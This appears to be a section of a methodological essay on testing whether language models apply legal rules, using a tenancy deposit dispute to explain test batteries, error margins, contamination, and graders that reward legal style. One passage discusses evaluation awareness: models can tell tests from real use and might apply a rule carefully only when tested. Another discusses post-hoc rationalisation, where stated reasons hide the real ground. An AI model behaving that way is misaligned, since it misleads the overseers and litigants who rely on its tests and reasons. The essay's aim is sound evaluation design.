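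Liu and Li (2025) report in *How do judges use large language models?* that judges at a court in Shenzhen make an initial decision, have a language model write reasoning to support it, and then revise the result. Revising the reasoning may preserve some of the check that writing it would provide. But a model that can argue fluently for either side can usually write a plausible opinion even for a bad decision, so the judge gets less warning that the decision is bad.

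### Are the parties owed the real reasons?

A losing tenant may want to know why the landlord won, not only how someone could defend the result. Volokh replies that judges often cannot be sure why they reached a judgment. He concludes that a program should give the most persuasive explanation and need not give "a true account of why the result was reached". He accepts that people would condemn a judge who ruled to win re-election, but argues that a program has no real views to conceal. Posner, in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, treats the same gap between reasons and motivations as an obstacle to replacing judges.

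Volokh is right that every court would fail a duty to give litigants a complete causal account of its decision. But a court can still be held to a more modest duty not to offer one ground for a decision that it made on another, forbidden one. The judge seeking re-election breaches this duty, and so does a court that uses a program that favours whoever is asking and then cites the 30-day limit as its reason. Although the program does not intend to deceive, the tenant will spend the appeal contesting a ground that did not decide the case. The court could meet its duty without understanding every computation, by showing that forbidden factors do not change the program's verdicts.

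### When the method permits departure

GPT-4o took a formalist approach to the war-crimes appeal. Posner and Saran, quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), suggest that the human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Schauer argues the opposite, that rules should sometimes restrict the people who apply them. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) goes further and argues that a consistent textualist must welcome replacing judges with machines.

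The war-crimes appeal is weak evidence that the judges were exercising a valuable power to depart from precedent. A judge who openly departs from a rule gives a reason that others can dispute, but these judges did not mention the defendant's characteristics. They may have seen that the precedent would cause an injustice, or just liked one defendant more than the other.

Before judging a departure from the method, a tester has to decide whether the method permits it and on what grounds. Suppose a landlord sends the list late, on day 31, and the delay does not harm the tenant. The correct verdict depends on which version of the deposit rule the prompt gives.

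| Rule on late lists | A flood made earlier delivery impossible | The landlord forgot | The landlord forgot but is very likeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | return | return | return |
| The court must excuse a delay that the landlord could not prevent | keep | return | return |
| The court may excuse a delay that does the tenant no harm | either | either | same as for any forgetful landlord |

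A tester who chooses a row after seeing the results can make any verdict in the flood case look like a success, calling the model faithful to the rule if it returns the deposit and wise if it lets the landlord keep it. If the tester chooses the first row beforehand, excusing the landlord is an error, however humane it seems, while the second row makes it an error to refuse, however strict that seems. The third row has no single correct verdict, but the tester can still check whether the model stops excusing the delay when it harms the tenant, and whether the landlord's charm affects the verdict.

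## How should a test be designed so that its result supports the conclusion?

A tester who can choose the governing rule, cases, edits or scoring after seeing the verdicts can defend almost any model. The tester should therefore begin by writing down the claim being tested. For the deposit dispute, it could be "This model applies the 30-day rule and its exception to disputes described in a paragraph of plain English." A good result would support that claim, but not claims about other statutes or real tenancy files.

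NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI evaluation, recommends preregistration, meaning that testers fix the experiments and research aims before collecting data. Testers usually have to adjust their prompts first, for instance because the model keeps answering "it depends". The guide recommends making these adjustments on cases that are not used in the final test, and lists tuning prompts on the final cases among the most common and serious mistakes.

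### The battery

For the deposit rule, the tester has a program generate 400 new disputes and their gold labels, using 40 templates with ten disputes each. Every template tells a different story. The model then answers several versions of these disputes, each in a separate conversation:

1. The dispute as generated.
2. An immaterial change, such as the tenant's job or which party is asking.
3. A material change, such as moving the list from day 20 to day 40 when the tenant left an address.
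4. A rule substitution, in which the prompt states a longer or shorter limit that reverses the verdict.
5. An authority swap. The prompt supplies a fire code as well as the deposit statute and asks whether the landlord broke the fire code. The tester uses only disputes where the answers under the two laws differ.

The tester also collects disputes published before the model's training cut-off, to compare with the new ones.

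The table shows what each explanation of a correct verdict predicts in each test. Explanations with the same letter in a column predict the same result, so that column's test cannot distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Immaterial change | Material change | New limit | Novel case | Authority swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | stays (A) | changes correctly (A) | follows new limit (A) | right (A) | changes correctly (A) |
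| Remembered answer | stays (A) | stays (B) | old verdict (B) | guesses (B) | stays (B) |
| Surface cue | changes if the edit touches the cue (B) | stays (B) | old verdict (B) | right if the cue fits (C) | stays (B) |
| Post-hoc rationalisation | changes if the edit touches the hidden ground (B) | stays (B) | old verdict, new argument (B) | right if the hidden ground fits (C) | stays, new citation (B) |

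Material changes, new limits and authority swaps distinguish following the method from every other explanation, but a model's failure on these tests doesn't show which of the others is right. Surface cues and post-hoc rationalisation have the same letter in every column because an irrelevant feature decides the case in both. The tester can find that feature by changing candidates one at a time, first replacing "written list" with "itemised letter" and then changing who asks. The tester needs a faithfulness test to find out whether the model's explanation gives that feature as a reason.

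The table also applies only if a single explanation accounts for all of a model's answers. A model that applies the rule in most disputes and recalls the answers to the rest will score somewhere in between. A model that fails only under the new limit may be competently applying the familiar 30-day rule, in which case it is following a method, though not the supplied rule.

### How many cases

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a score. If a model is right on a share p of n independent cases, the 95% margin is

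margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5:

| Cases | 95% margin near 50% |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

A model that gets 15 of 30 disputes right could have a true rate from 32% to 68%. Sadhu and colleagues used samples of this size in their authority swaps, so Qwen3-14B's 31% on the human rights cases could reflect a true rate from 14% to 48%.

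The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a model that gets all 30 disputes right, yet a model that gets one in eleven wrong on average would still get all 30 right about 6% of the time. Better formulas give lopsided intervals. For example, 83 right answers out of 100 give a range of 74% to 89% in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation department (ISED).

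Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a tester tries 20 kinds of immaterial edit and uses the usual 5% threshold for each, about one will appear to matter by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison between models, including those a tester might have left out of the report.

### Why pairs stay together

Suppose a model gets 80% of the original disputes right and 80% of the edited ones. If it fails on the same disputes in both versions, it gets both versions right in 80% of the pairs. If its failures never coincide, it gets both right in only 60%. The averages are the same in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires counting the pairs.

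Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Say the model gets 320 of the 400 disputes right under the 30-day limit and 280 under the new limit, a drop of ten points. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a margin of error of 6.0 points. Suppose 48 disputes went from right to wrong, eight went from wrong to right, and the other 344 did not change. Pairing the results then reduces the margin to 3.5 points, because disputes that are easy or hard in both versions no longer add noise.

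The formula understates the margin when a test counts repeated answers to the same dispute. If a tester asks about each of 30 disputes 20 times, the formula gives a margin of 4 points for the 600 answers. But if the model always answers a given dispute the same way, the other 570 answers add nothing and the margin is still 18 points. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, 20 repeats would reduce the margin to about 11 points, and no number of repeats could reduce it below 10.

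How much this matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions is enough to measure accuracy on the benchmark. The claim about the deposit rule concerns the wider population, so testing it requires more disputes.

Disputes built from one template are not fully independent either. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the uncertainty about three times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. The deposit tester should therefore treat the 40 templates as the units when calculating margins of error. Many evaluators are less careful, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites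 a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Faults in the cases

Experts may dispute a gold label. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes 15 German exam scripts, each marked by 15 or 16 examiners. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Much of this disagreement was presumably about the quality of the answers rather than who should win, but experts can also disagree about verdicts. The remedy is to have at least three lawyers label each dispute independently before any model sees it, and to move any on which they disagree into a separate set of open questions, so that the claim covers only clear cases.

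An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Moving the list from day 20 to day 40 makes the landlord late, but it also makes the landlord look careless, so a model that punished carelessness would pass the test. To rule this out, the tester can make the same edit under a 45-day limit, where day 40 is still on time and the edit should have no effect. Someone who has not seen the original should also read the edited dispute and write down its date, address and damage, so that the tester can spot any accidental change.

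A model may score lower on new disputes than on published ones simply because the new ones are harder, and this could be mistaken for a sign that it memorised the published ones. The writer's opinion of how hard the disputes are is a poor guide. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels on a science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 models. One remedy is to test an older model that has seen neither the new disputes nor the published ones. If it also does worse on the new disputes, they are probably harder.

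To test later models, the tester can publish a random half of the disputes and keep the rest private. Random selection makes the halves about equally difficult, so a higher score on the published half suggests that the model has seen it. ISED recommends holding back part of a test for this purpose, but warns that developers can use the published part to generate similar training data. That would raise scores on both halves and hide some of the gap between them.

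### Graders that reward legal style

A program can read the verdict if the model has to put it in a fixed field, but a person or, more often, another language model has to judge the reasons.

Automated graders respond to features unrelated to quality. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers, with a label on each saying who had written it. Both graders preferred answers labelled "expert" to those labelled "human", and "human" to "LLM". The answers were general explanations and creative writing, but legal vocabulary could plausibly influence such graders too. Nagl cites studies with similar findings for human markers, in which law students' marks rose with the length of the answer and the amount of jargon.

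A grader that works on human answers may fail on a model's. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer. Compared with one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini's marks met the statistical standard on human-written solutions but not on model-written ones, which are the ones a tester needs to grade.

Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, the automated grader rejected about 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Using several graders doesn't solve the problem, because they can all miss the same thing. Nagl reports that when the regulations for a Thai bar exam didn't address a point, 22 of 26 automated graders agreed or nearly agreed with the majority of the examiners, and none reproduced the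 defensible minority view.

Nagl recommends testing the grader on answers whose proper marks are known. For the deposit rule, the tester could take a good answer and make these changes:

- Delete the sentence saying that day 20 falls within the limit. The mark should fall.
- Add a paragraph of legal padding or an invented precedent. The mark should not rise.
- Replace the whole answer with a copy of the facts. The mark should be close to zero.

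Lawyers should then mark a sample of the tested model's own answers without seeing the grader's marks. The grader's agreement with the lawyers is most informative when compared with the lawyers' agreement with one another.

### Prompts that reveal what the tester wants

If a model is told to name the statute it relies on, as Sadhu and colleagues in effect told theirs, nearly every answer will name one. A better prompt supplies the deposit statute, the fire code and a noise ordinance, asks what should happen to the deposit and why, and lets the model choose which authority to rely on. Some disputes should fall under none of the three, and every prompt should allow "none of these" as an answer.

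The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models also distinguish evaluations from real use internally.

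These results measure whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals of recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour, but it is unknown whether recognition also affects verdicts in deposit disputes. Comparing the two versions in a pair offers partial protection, since both look equally like a test. It would not help if the model applied the rule carefully in every test question but sided with the customer in ordinary use.

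The tester can check whether recognising a test changes a model's answers by presenting the same facts as an exam question and as an angry landlord's e-mail. Because the e-mail is also messier, a third version should put its text under an exam heading. If the model fails only on the version that looks like a real e-mail, the messy text is unlikely to be the reason. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its scores. NAAIMES notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

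### Questions the method leaves open

In a dispute like the one over the captioned photographs, marking either verdict wrong would penalise a defensible answer. Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners must not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weak argument can still earn fewer points.

Snoswell and colleagues propose a similar standard for moral questions. Under their standard, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

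For the photographs, the tester can score three things, each of which a crude strategy could pass on its own:

| Measure | What earns the mark | Strategy that would pass it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | The verdict is one that the experts accept | Tossing a coin |
| Consistency | The verdict stays the same when only immaterial facts change | Always siding with the landlord |
| Recognition | The model says that the rule allows either verdict | Calling every question open |

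The tester therefore needs all three measures. The tester must also include some disputes with clear answers, to catch a model that always favours landlords or calls every dispute open.

A design from Libert and colleagues tests consistency in more detail. They wrote five paraphrases of each moral dilemma at five levels of severity and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. At a single level, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. In the deposit dispute, the levels could be set by captioning none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the photographs. More captions may help the landlord's case or make no difference, but they should never weaken it. The tester also has to allow for chance, because when a model chooses an action in about half of 100 runs, the rates for equivalent paraphrases will typically vary by about five points.

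### What the report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to disagree with it. A hypothetical report on the deposit battery might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Applies the deposit rule and its exception to one-paragraph disputes in English |
| Model and dates | Exact version and provider; training cut-off; days on which the test ran |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, runs per dispute, full prompts |
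| Case sources | 400 disputes from 40 templates, written after the cut-off; 200 kept private |
| Expert agreement | Three lawyers agreed on 388 disputes; the other 12 moved to the open set |
| Main result | Both verdicts right in 326 of 388 material pairs (84%, interval 79% to 89%, calculated by template) |
| Failed pairs | All 62, classified by error; full text for those in the public half |
| Interests | Who paid, and any ties to the developer |

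A model's settings can substantially change the result. Libert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, could shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. NAAIMES also warns that companies serving the same model may run versions with significantly different capabilities, so the model's name is not enough to identify what was tested.

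Readers can use the failed pairs to check the tester's interpretation, for instance by separating miscounted dates from failures to apply the limit. German examination law similarly treats a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake as a follow-on error, and examiners may not penalise the same mistake twice.
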